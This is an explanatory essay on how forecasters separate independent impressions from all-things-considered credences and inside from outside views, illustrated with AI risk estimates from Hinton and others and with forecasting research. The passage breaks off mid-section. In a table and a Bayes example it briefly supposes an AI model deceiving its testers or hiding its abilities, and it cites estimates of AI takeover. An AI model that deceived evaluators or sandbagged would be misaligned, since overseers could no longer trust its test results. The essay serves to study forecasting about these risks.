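# Independent impressions, inside views and all-things-considered credences in AI alignment research

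## The two distinctions and what they are for

Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, often hold two probabilities for the same claim. One comes from their own reasoning alone. The other also accounts for what informed colleagues think and for the chance that their own reasoning is mistaken. The two can differ greatly, so anyone who quotes a forecast without asking which kind it is can badly misread it. A separate distinction, between "inside" and "outside" views, concerns the kind of reasoning behind a probability. People often confuse the two distinctions.

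Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave both kinds of number in one answer. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, posted a question-and-answer session with him on June 27, 2024. About 38 minutes into the recording, he put the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) at more than 50%. He said he doesn't usually give that number because other people think the risk is lower. He said a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was more like 10 to 20%.

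People have mostly quoted only one half of that answer. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes only the "more than 50 percent" and introduces it as Hinton's personal estimate. TechSpot quotes only the 10 to 20%, which Hinton there calls "just a wild guess". Constantin (2026) also gives only the 10 to 20%, in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, an article about Hinton's quarrel with the head of the chip company Nvidia. Someone who reads only the book's website will therefore think Hinton considers disaster more likely than not, the opposite of what the news articles suggest.

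### Whose judgement counts

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 20% in a claim should be willing to risk one dollar to win four if the claim is true. If they assign credences well, about one in five of the claims they rate at 20% will turn out to be true.

Credences are only comparable when they are about the same claim, which makes comparison difficult in this field. Hinton's 10 to 20% refers to "the existential threat" in the METR session, to AI "taking over" in TechSpot, and to AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades in Constantin's article. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period at 46%. If Anyone Builds It reproduces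 both figures. The website also criticizes p(doom), the field's nickname for a person's probability of catastrophe, because people can have a similarly high p(doom) for different reasons. One person may think nobody can prevent the disaster, while another thinks people could prevent it but won't, and these beliefs call for quite different responses.

*Deference* means moving one's belief towards someone else's because they hold it, without checking their reasons. An *independent impression* is the credence a person would have if they gave no weight to the mere fact that others hold their views. *Independent impression*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a belief formed without deference and traces the name to an exchange among bloggers. An *all-things-considered credence* also takes into account others' views and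 the chance that one's own reasoning is wrong. The writer Gregory Lewis makes the same distinction with the phrases "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

"Independent" is slightly misleading, because an independent impression can draw on other people's arguments. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he had come to around a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome, and that he had spent weeks asking people for arguments that would convince him not to worry. If someone had given him a good argument, and he had checked it and dropped to 5%, the 5% would still have been an independent impression. If he had dropped to 5% because so many of his colleagues seemed relaxed, he would have been deferring to them.

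The allowance for one's own mistakes needs no deference either. Suppose a researcher's argument, taken at face value, supports a credence of 90%. The researcher also knows that about a third of their past arguments of this sort turned out to have a hole, and that without this one they would be at 30%. Allowing for that gives

2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%.

On a strict reading, the 70% is still an independent impression, because it doesn't incorporate anyone else's opinion. Someone who reports the 90% as their impression and applies the correction only to their all-things-considered figure is using the terms slightly differently, so it is worth asking which sense they mean.

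The main use of the distinction is to stop people from counting the same opinion twice. Hinton's lower figure already includes the views of people he knows. Suppose one of them hears "10 to 20%" and moves towards it out of respect for Hinton. That person is now partly deferring to their own earlier opinion, and they never learn that Hinton's own reasoning gives a figure above 50%, which would have been new information. This is a reason for people to share their independent impressions, labelled as such. For choosing a career or a research project, the usual advice is to go by the all-things-considered credence because it takes in more of the evidence, though not everyone in the field accepts that advice.

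### What kind of reasoning

An *inside view* is a judgement based on the details and causal workings of the case at hand. An *outside view*, in its original sense, is a judgement based on how a set of similar past cases, called the *reference class*, turned out. A software team that estimates its finishing date by listing the remaining tasks is taking an inside view. If it bases the estimate on how late its last ten projects ran, it is taking an outside view, with those ten projects as the reference class.

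An outside view can take very little effort to produce, which is both its attraction and its weakness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%. Somebody who knew nothing about how AI works could still come up with a number. AI research is conventionally dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and no AI has taken over in the 70 years since. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. After *n* years without an event, the chance of it in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), provided one began by treating every possible yearly rate as equally probable. With *n* = 70, that is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

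But an AI program of 1970 could not have taken over anything, so most of those 70 years provide little evidence about the risk. If the count starts in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, *n* is 4 and the formula gives 1/6, or about 17%. Christiano's 10% sits between the two results, but this doesn't support it, because a different starting year can give a very different result. With only four years of record, the result also depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption, which gives one half for *n* = 0. Neither result is a forecast, but they show how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class.

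None of this involved anybody else's opinion, and that is why the two distinctions have to stay separate. One asks whose judgement a person is counting, the other what kind of reasoning produced it. Each combination occurs in practice:

| | Inside view | Outside view |
|---|---|---|
| **One's own judgement** | A researcher works through what a training method rewards and concludes that there is a 30% chance the model learns to deceive its testers. | A researcher, working alone, counts how many past safety fixes still worked on the next generation of models and uses that share as the forecast for a new fix. |
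| **Someone else's judgement** | A funder who cannot follow the argument about training adopts the researcher's 30%, because the researcher is an expert. | A journalist adopts a forecasting team's figure for how often AI projects miss their deadlines, without looking at which projects the team counted. |

The funder in the table adopts an expert's number, which rests entirely on that expert's account of how training works. This can feel like taking an outside view, and some writers use the term loosely enough to cover it, but the funder hasn't used a reference class. If the funder picks the expert by track record, the reasoning about whom to trust is an outside view, with the expert's earlier forecasts as the reference class, but the funder's resulting belief about the model is still deference.

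An all-things-considered credence can draw on all four cells of the table, so it doesn't belong to any single one. Hinton's "more than 50%" belongs somewhere in the top row, and his 10 to 20% combines the top and bottom rows.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

How far should one opinion move another? The question is easier to handle in odds than in percentages. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, then takes one multiplication:

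new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 20% that a model is hiding some of its abilities. A test then gives a result that has a 60% chance of occurring if the model is hiding some abilities and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1/4 to 3/4 and the credence rises to 3/7, or about 43%.

Other people's opinions are evidence too, and the same rule applies to them. Hinton offered no such calculation, but we can work backwards from his answer to estimate how much weight he gave to the doubts of the people he knows. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, while 20% is 1 to 4 and 10% is 1 to 9. Moving from 50% to between 10% and 20% would mean updating as though those doubts were four to nine times as probable if AI is not going to cause a catastrophe as they would be if it is. Hinton's own figure was above 50%, so the true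 ratio is higher still. To move that far, one has to believe that these people would probably have been more worried if the danger were real.

How much a group's agreement counts as evidence also depends on whether its members made up their minds separately. Suppose five colleagues each doubt the danger, and each doubt, taken alone, is twice as probable if there is no danger as if there is. If the five reached their doubts separately, the ratios multiply, and together the doubts favor "no danger" by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. If four of them took the fifth's word for it, the factor is only 2.

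Near 0% and 100%, percentages hide large differences. Moving from 95% to 99.999% means moving from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 99,999 to 1, which would take evidence with a likelihood ratio above 5,000. In the METR session, Hinton said Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of disaster, but *If Anyone Builds It* corrects this, calling five nines "an insane degree of confidence". Deferring to people requires knowing what they think, and even well-connected researchers get this wrong.

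### Why alignment research leans on such judgements

Researchers run experiments on today's models, but the field's central questions are about systems that do not exist yet, such as whether people could keep control of an AI much more capable than themselves. No experiment available now settles whether a result from a present model will carry over to them, so researchers have to use their judgment.

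Reference classes are not much help either. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*, reports that when Hinton was asked about the danger on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026, he thought 10% a not unreasonable estimate and 1% a silly one. He then said that nobody knows how to calculate a proper figure, because humanity has never dealt with a technology that might soon be smarter than people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was no more precise in 2011, when he put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

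Feedback is slow as well. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts knows roughly how far to trust their judgement. Hinton told *Newsnight* that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less. Even on the shortest of these timelines, a forecaster waits years for a single result. In the interview that Constantin describes, Hinton said of AI that if it takes over, "you don't get a second chance", so nobody could use that result to make better forecasts.

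Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has called Hinton's 10 to 20% risk estimate "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that no data yield the figure, but none yield a figure near zero either. A company deciding whether to build the next system still has to act on some view of the risk, stated or not.

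That leaves researchers with their own arguments and one another's opinions, and those opinions differ widely. If Anyone Builds It cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A researcher whose own reasoning leads to 50%, or to 1%, has to decide how much weight to give several hundred informed people who disagree, and may not find out who was right for a decade.

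## Inside and outside views in forecasting research, 1979 to 2016

The inside and outside views come from research on questions that resolve much sooner than most questions about AI, such as how many copies a novel will sell or when a student will hand in a thesis. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department that became a journal article in 1979, distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. "Singular" information describes the case at hand, such as a novel's author, style and plot. "Distributional" information describes how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. Kahneman and Tversky, both psychologists, thought people rely on singular information even when it is scarce and unreliable. They called the neglect of distributional information "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

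One result of this neglect is the *planning fallacy*, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite knowing that earlier ones ran late. Planners tend to work through the parts of the plan, which Kahneman and Tversky called an internal approach. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are ten, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An external approach bases the estimate on how long such projects usually take, a figure that already includes delays nobody would have thought to list. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) calls the internal approach the "inside view".

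### The curriculum team

Kahneman and Lovallo illustrate the difference with one of Kahneman's own projects. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reprints the passage. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a high-school curriculum about judgement and decision-making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many months they needed to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

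He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, to recall how long other teams that had started from nothing had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team's resources were slightly below average. The team dropped the subject and carried on, and the work took about eight years. In a later retelling, *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman names the expert as Seymour Fox and adds that the ministry had lost interest by the end and nobody ever used the textbook.

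Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke", and one project couldn't have tested the outside view anyway. Fox's first estimate, which was about two years like everyone else's, is more revealing because Fox knew the history of the other teams but hadn't connected it with this one until Kahneman asked.

The team members also wrote their estimates privately, before any discussion, so none of them deferred to the others. Their estimates still clustered around two years, because everyone extrapolated from the same outline and the same couple of finished chapters. Someone who treated each estimate as separate evidence and multiplied the likelihood ratios would have become very confident of a badly wrong answer. Collecting independent impressions prevents copying, but people who reason from the same information can still make the same mistake.

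### How students predict their own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for the same error in five studies of university students. In one, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. On average, the students' best guess was that they would finish in 33.9 days, and they took 55.5. These averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% finished by their best-guess date. The students had also estimated when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

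Students who predicted that they would take longer generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 is the maximum, but the predictions were about three weeks too early on average.

In another study, 104 students predicted when they would finish one piece of academic work and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle. The academic work took 10.7 days on average against a prediction of 5.8. Telling students beforehand that their predictions would be checked made no difference, so they weren't just trying to look good. They had been 74% confident on average of finishing the academic work within the time they predicted, and 37% did. When Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting, 71% of the thoughts were about how the work would go and 3% were about what might go wrong. Another 7% were about past experience, mostly earlier successes.

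Buehler and colleagues tested whether it would help to make people look at their record. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group only predicted when they would finish. The second recalled when they had finished similar assignments before making their prediction. The third did this too, but also had to work out the date they would finish this exercise if they kept to their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen.

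| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted date | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering past tasks did very little on its own, which fits the curriculum story. Applying the record to the new task removed the optimism, but the average error stayed the same size because some students now predicted dates that were too late. The record was also a poor guide to this exercise. Students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but most finished considerably earlier this time, so copying their usual pattern would have made most predictions too pessimistic.

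Outsiders weren't more accurate either. In the last study, another 123 students each predicted when someone from the first group would finish. On average, the outsiders predicted 8.5 days, while the people doing the work had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The outsiders were far more likely to mention the person's past record, but they overestimated by about as much as the others had underestimated. Later research, reviewed in *Backward planning*, has found that people underestimate completion times for a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. That bias is well established, but the 1994 experiments give much weaker support to the idea that looking at past cases makes individual forecasts more accurate.

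### From a reference class to a forecast

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure for combining what a forecaster knows about the specific case with information about similar cases. They illustrated it with an editor who has to predict the sales of a book.

1. Choose a reference class. The editor might use all hardcover novels, books on the same topic or books by the same author.
2. Find out how results in the class are distributed. Suppose the average book in it sells 4,000 copies.
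3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The editor likes the manuscript and says 12,000, which places the book well above the class average.
4. Judge how well such estimates usually predict results. The editor expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, a rough stand-in for the correlation between estimates and results.
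5. Move the estimate towards the class average, keeping only that fraction of the distance: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The fourth step largely determines the balance between inside and outside views, because it estimates how well the editor's impressions have matched results. An editor who picked the better seller only 60% of the time would get a figure of 0.2 and a forecast of 5,600 copies. One who did no better than a coin toss should predict 4,000 for every book, however good it seemed. People tend to be overconfident about their track records too, so Kahneman and Tversky warned that the editor may remember the hits and forget the misses.

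Kahneman and Tversky applied the same idea to the range of uncertainty. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one book is the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation. With *r* = 0.6, the editor's range should be 80% as wide as the range for the class. With *r* = 0.4, it should be 92% as wide, so even a fairly informative impression justifies only slightly more precision. They offered all this as a suggestion for better practice and said nobody had yet systematically evaluated it.

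In the post *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky goes further and tells readers to ask how long similar projects took "without considering any of the special properties of this project". This is equivalent to setting the correlation at zero in Kahneman and Tversky's procedure. It guards well against wishful thinking, but it would have discarded everything the thesis students knew about which of them would finish first. Yudkowsky limits the advice to projects that broadly resemble a class of earlier ones.

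Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made the method a tool for setting budgets. *From Nobel Prize to project management* traces his "reference class forecasting" to Kahneman and Tversky. They had already suggested predicting a project's percentage cost overrun instead of its total cost, so that very different projects could be compared. Suppose half of comparable rail lines overran by more than 40%, and one in five by more than 60%. A city with an estimate of £200 million should then budget £280 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £320 million for an 80% chance.

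This correction applies whatever the reason the estimates were too low. Buehler and colleagues point out that the backers of a big public project may deliberately understate its cost to win approval. Honest optimism and deliberate understatement both contribute to the record of overruns, so the same increase corrects for both.

In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use the method alongside traditional ones, particularly for non-routine projects. *The outside view*, a chapter in an online textbook, lists Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail railway among the projects where the method has informed decisions. Both opened years late and well over budget. These results show that a budget based on past overruns can still be too small, though two bad results can't refute a method that gives a range of outcomes.

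### The Good Judgment Project

A much larger test came from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which the team gave some forecasters, chosen at random, less than an hour of training on comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging several estimates, updating on news and common biases.

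The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result for each possible answer, then adds up the squares. Someone who gives 75% to the right answer on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

Trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones in all four years, by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the first year, the average score was 0.38 for trained forecasters and 0.42 for untrained ones. On yes-or-no questions, that is the difference between always giving the right answer a probability of about 56% and always giving it about 54%. The effect is small, but impressive for an hour of training. The team assigned the training at random, so the trained group is unlikely to have simply contained better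 forecasters.

It is less clear that comparison classes caused the improvement. In the first year, another group received "scenario training", which taught them to question assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine best and worst cases. Most of this is inside-view reasoning, and it improved scores by 11%, as much as the other training did. From the second year on, the project combined the two in a single course.

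The more direct evidence comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast. The 580 explanations that cited comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, against 0.37 for those with no box ticked. But forecasters chose when to tick the comparison-class box. Better forecasters may have used comparison classes more often, or forecasters may have looked for a class mainly when a good one was easy to find. Chang and colleagues caution against concluding that the other lessons did nothing.

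The questions also had short horizons. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the 199 questions of the first two years, which stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, and whether the credit agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt between October 3 and November 30, 2011.

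Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It warns that the project's results may not apply to technology or to more distant events. In Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of expert forecasts had fallen towards chance by five years out. AI Impacts still thought the practices were worth adopting, since nothing about them was specific to geopolitics.

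### Events without precedent

Chang and colleagues see their results as support for the outside view even on events that sceptics call unique, such as a possible Greek exit from the euro in 2014. No country had ever left the euro, but countries had left other currency unions, and governments had been through many debt crises. A forecaster could also ask how often dramatic changes that get heavy news coverage happen within the next few months. The tournaments are decent evidence that this kind of thinking helps when an event is new in its details but similar to past events.

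Outside views help little with events that have no similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky called some questions "essentially unique", including the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. They wrote that an expert has to rely on singular information alone for these questions. For less extreme cases, they suggested rephrasing the question. Someone estimating England's share of the world market for a future transport system could start from its share in other technologies, allow for the trend, and then ask how transport might differ.

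Tetlock gives similar advice, as AI Impacts summarizes it. A forecaster should break a hard question into parts, look for past cases that bear on each one, and only then adjust cautiously for the details. This can help with AI, where there are records of how often companies miss release dates or how long a type of safeguard lasts. But the forecaster still has to decide how the parts fit together, and for an unprecedented event there is no record to check that decision against.

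### Which class?

Even where past cases are plentiful, a forecaster has to choose among them. Chang and colleagues give an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, eight of the world's 194 countries had nuclear weapons or probably did, about 4%. Including chemical and biological weapons raised the count to 26, or 13%. In the Middle East, it was three of 18 countries, or 17%. Policymakers had treated the weapons as a certainty, and any of these rates should have made them less sure.

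But Iraq also belonged to the much smaller group of states that had used chemical weapons in war. The rate in that group was presumably much higher, and the group seems the more relevant comparison. Using it would have moved a forecast toward the wrong answer, since Iraq turned out not to have the weapons.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Any case belongs to many classes, the event is more frequent in some than in others, and nothing about the case alone determines which frequency to use as the event's probability. Philosophers have usually treated the problem as an objection to frequentism, the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories also face versions of it, including subjectivism, the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief.

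Forecasters don't avoid the reference class problem by calling their number a credence. A credence can be any number that fits with the person's other credences, but a useful one should also reflect the evidence. A forecaster who bases a credence on past cases still has to choose which cases to use. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) also locates the real difficulty in working out which objective facts should constrain a credence.

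Forecasters can reasonably reply that, in practice, they can test which reference classes predict better. Suppose a city wants to know whether its new tram line will go more than 25% over budget. Among past transport projects 40% did, but among tram lines 70% did. The city can test both figures on ten tram lines that it left out of the calculation, seven of which overran by that much. Forecasting 40% every time gives an average Brier score of 0.60, while forecasting 70% gives a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.42, so the narrower class predicts better here.

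Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad reference class may mix very different things, while a narrow one may contain so few cases that the next result falls outside the range of earlier ones. For the editor, they thought books on the same topic might be a reasonable compromise. Testing lets a forecaster choose between broad and narrow classes based on results rather than on which comparison sounds best.

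The reply doesn't fully solve Hájek's problem. A test shows which reference class works better over many cases, but someone still has to choose those cases. The city might have got a different answer if it had used tram lines from all over the world rather than only from its own country, or the reverse. This is usually tolerable with hundreds of past projects, because forecasts based on a badly chosen class will keep scoring badly. There are no past cases to score for AI systems that surpass people, so in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether any earlier transition was a fair comparison.

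## How the independent impression got its name, 2008 to 2009

Hanson and Yudkowsky had that argument on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. The independent impression got its name there earlier the same year, in a discussion of conformity.

The discussion was about experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch put one participant in a group of actors who all gave the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who wrote for the blog, went through the figures in *Conformity Questions*. Each participant faced a false consensus 12 times. A quarter never went along with it, 5% went along every time, and 32% of all answers were wrong. Finney thought this was too little conformity. He argued that when eight people tell someone that their perceptions are completely wrong, the eight are usually right.

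Rolf Nelson, a reader, complained in an April 12, 2008 comment, which the EA Forum entry quotes, that there was no generally accepted term for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others". Finney agreed and asked for suggestions the same day in a post called *Naming Beliefs*. The closest term he could think of was devil's advocacy, which he admitted didn't capture the idea. A devil's advocate may not believe the case they are making, whereas Nelson meant an opinion that the person's own reasoning supports.

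Hanson proposed "independent belief" and "first impression". Yudkowsky proposed "initial thought", "uncorrected impression" and "independent impression". Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, and others seconded "independent impression", but no clear consensus formed.

"First impression", "initial thought" and Nelson's wording all imply that the opinion came earlier in time. Finney's paraphrase was about what a person *would* believe if the mere fact of disagreement didn't sway them. The two versions differ for anyone who heard the consensus before thinking about the question, because that person never had an earlier opinion to report but can still ask what their own reasons support. Critics later questioned whether such a person can answer reliably.

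Finney's example was guessing how many beans are in a jar. He wrote that people who call out their guesses in turn are less accurate than people who write them down, because later guessers adjust to earlier ones. A commenter asked how this fitted with Hanson's claim that people pay too *little* attention to others' opinions.

Both can be true, because an adjustment that helps an individual can hurt the group. Suppose the jar holds 1,000 beans and three people's own guesses are 1,600, 600 and 800, which average 1,000. If they speak in turn, and the second and third people each move halfway towards the guess they have just heard, the second says 1,100 and the third says 950. Both are closer to the truth than their own guesses were, but the average of the three guesses is now about 1,217, because the first person's overestimate raised the other two.

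Another comment under Finney's post suggested a cruder way to keep a range of views in circulation. People could argue for minority positions while following the majority in practice, and others could be more forgiving of the hypocrisy. A label makes the hypocrisy unnecessary, because a person can say openly that their own reasoning supports one view and that they are acting on another.

### When ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

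Nelson's distinction was useful on this blog because several of its writers thought they should often give up their own opinions. Part of their case came from *Agreeing to Disagree*, in which Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. A *prior* is a credence before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the credence after it.

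The theorem makes strong assumptions. The two people must share a prior, so that they would agree about everything if they had the same information. Both must revise their credences by Bayes' rule without mistakes. Their credences must also be *common knowledge*, which means that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Aumann says two people can make their credences common knowledge by telling them to each other, provided they trust each other.

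The proof considers all the situations consistent with what is common knowledge between the two. In every one of them the first person's credence is *q*₁, whatever else that person privately knows, because otherwise that credence wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of the claim, averaged over all these situations, is therefore also *q*₁. The same reasoning about the second person gives *q*₂. Both averages cover the same situations and use the same prior, so *q*₁ = *q*₂. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he considered the mathematics trivial.

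Aumann also showed that people can know each other's credences and still disagree. His example can be described as a roll of a four-sided die. Ann learns whether the roll was low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), while Bob learns only whether it was a 4. Both consider the claim that the roll was a 1 or a 4, and it was in fact a 1. Ann knows the roll was low, so she gives the claim a credence of one half. Bob knows only that it wasn't a 4, so he gives it one third.

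Ann and Bob disagree even though each knows the other's credence. Ann can tell that Bob has ruled out a 4, and Bob can tell that Ann's credence is one half, since it would be one half after either a low or a high roll. But Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his credence, because the roll might have been a 3, and then Ann couldn't have told whether his credence was one third or he was certain.

The disagreement ends once they talk. Ann learns nothing new about the roll when Bob says "one third", but Bob now knows that she has heard his number. If she had seen a high roll, she would now know it was a 3, and her credence would drop to zero. She stays at one half, so Bob learns that the roll was low and moves to one half too. They reach agreement without describing any evidence, just by hearing each other's credences and whether those credences changed.

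Evidence is much harder to recover when people don't know how much of it the other person has. In another of Aumann's examples, two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each privately tosses it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. Laplace's rule, in its general form, gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so their credences are 2/3 and 1/3. When they compare credences, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

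Now suppose each has made four tosses without knowing how many the other made. One got three heads and the other got one. The rule gives 4/6 and 2/6, the same 2/3 and 1/3 as after single tosses, though each report now has four times as much evidence behind it. Aumann thought each person might reasonably favour their own tosses at first, but his theorem implies that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised numbers.

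Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and that this might count against the assumption of a shared prior. But he didn't think it settled the matter, because people may also suspect each other of systematic biases, such as those Kahneman and Tversky had documented. His theorem doesn't help two people decide which of them is biased.

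### From agreement to the majority view

Some bloggers drew practical advice from Aumann's result. The LessWrong Wiki's *Modesty argument* describes the idea that two rational people who disagree about a matter of fact should each move towards the other until they agree, since neither should favour evidence just because they gathered it. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen had made a related case in "Are Disagreements Honest?". Econlib quotes their argument that an opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". They accepted that Aumann's result depended on many strong assumptions.

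Finney went further with what he called "philosophical majoritarianism", a position Hanson quotes in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*. Finney held that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgement, and that one should depart from it only for very strong reasons. Most people don't accept this principle, so it seems to be wrong by its own standard. Finney replied that people are biased towards overconfidence, so they would reject the principle even if it were correct. That reply is consistent, but someone who rejects the majority's view on another subject could often make a similar one.

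Hanson also asked what kind of average to take. If one person says 1% and another says 49%, the ordinary average is 25%. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 7%.

Aumann's theorem doesn't support averaging of either kind. Under the theorem, ideal reasoners end up with the same credence, but it need not lie between the ones they started with. *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, by Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, shows this with an example. Jane and James both start with a 20% credence that a coin is biased to land heads 75% of the time. Jane gets five heads in five flips and moves to 65%, while James gets four heads in his own five flips and moves to 39%. The average is 52%.

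Between them, though, they have seen nine heads in ten flips. Jane's results are about 7.6 times as probable if the coin is biased as if it is fair, and James's are about 2.5 times as probable. Multiplying these gives a likelihood ratio of about 19, which raises the odds that the coin is biased from 1:4 to nearly 5:1, or 83%. Both should become more confident than either was before they spoke.

So majoritarianism needs its own justification, and Finney's was that people are overconfident. That is a good reason to take other people's opinions seriously, but a weaker reason to adopt their average, which can be too cautious when they have separate evidence. Doing better than the average requires knowing what each opinion is based on. As Cowen and Hanson said, an opinion may well summarize everything a person knows, but that includes what other people think.

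### Three reports of 25%

Suppose everyone in a research group starts with a 10% credence that a widely used safety test is flawed. Three members then each say they are at 25%. What should a listener who also started at 10% conclude?

A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Each report therefore reflects a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three people found separate pieces of evidence, the ratios multiply:

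1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9 = 3.

Odds of 3 to 1 are a credence of 75%. But perhaps only one of the three found anything, and the other two moved to 25% because they trust that person. Then there is only one piece of evidence:

1/9 × 3 = 1/3.

In the second case, the listener should stop at 25%. The three reports are the same in both cases and average 25%, which is far too low in the first case, where the listener should be at 75%. A listener who has heard the reports and thinks the two explanations equally likely should be at 50%, halfway between the two figures, although that would be wrong under either explanation.

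Labels solve this problem. In the first case, all three people give 25% as their independent impression. In the second, one person does, and the other two give an independent impression of 10% and an all-things-considered credence of 25%. The listener uses only the independent impressions, so in the second case they multiply the odds by 3 only once, because an unchanged 10% has a likelihood ratio of 1. The two who deferred may have been right to do so, and they can keep acting on their 25%.

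Asch's experiment is an extreme version of the second case. The participant heard a roomful of matching answers, but Asch had scripted all of them, so they carried no more information than one. Many participants probably weren't persuaded anyway, since conformity fell by about two thirds when Asch let people write their answers instead of saying them aloud. What people say in front of a group may be neither their independent impression nor their all-things-considered credence, and a label only helps if they report honestly.

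### "Individual impressions" and Hanson's objection

In March 2009 Salamon and Rayhawk returned to Nelson's idea in a LessWrong post, *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*. They wanted a mental equivalent of hand-washing, simple habits that would help accurate beliefs spread and stop inaccurate ones from spreading, even when the people passing them on couldn't tell which were which.

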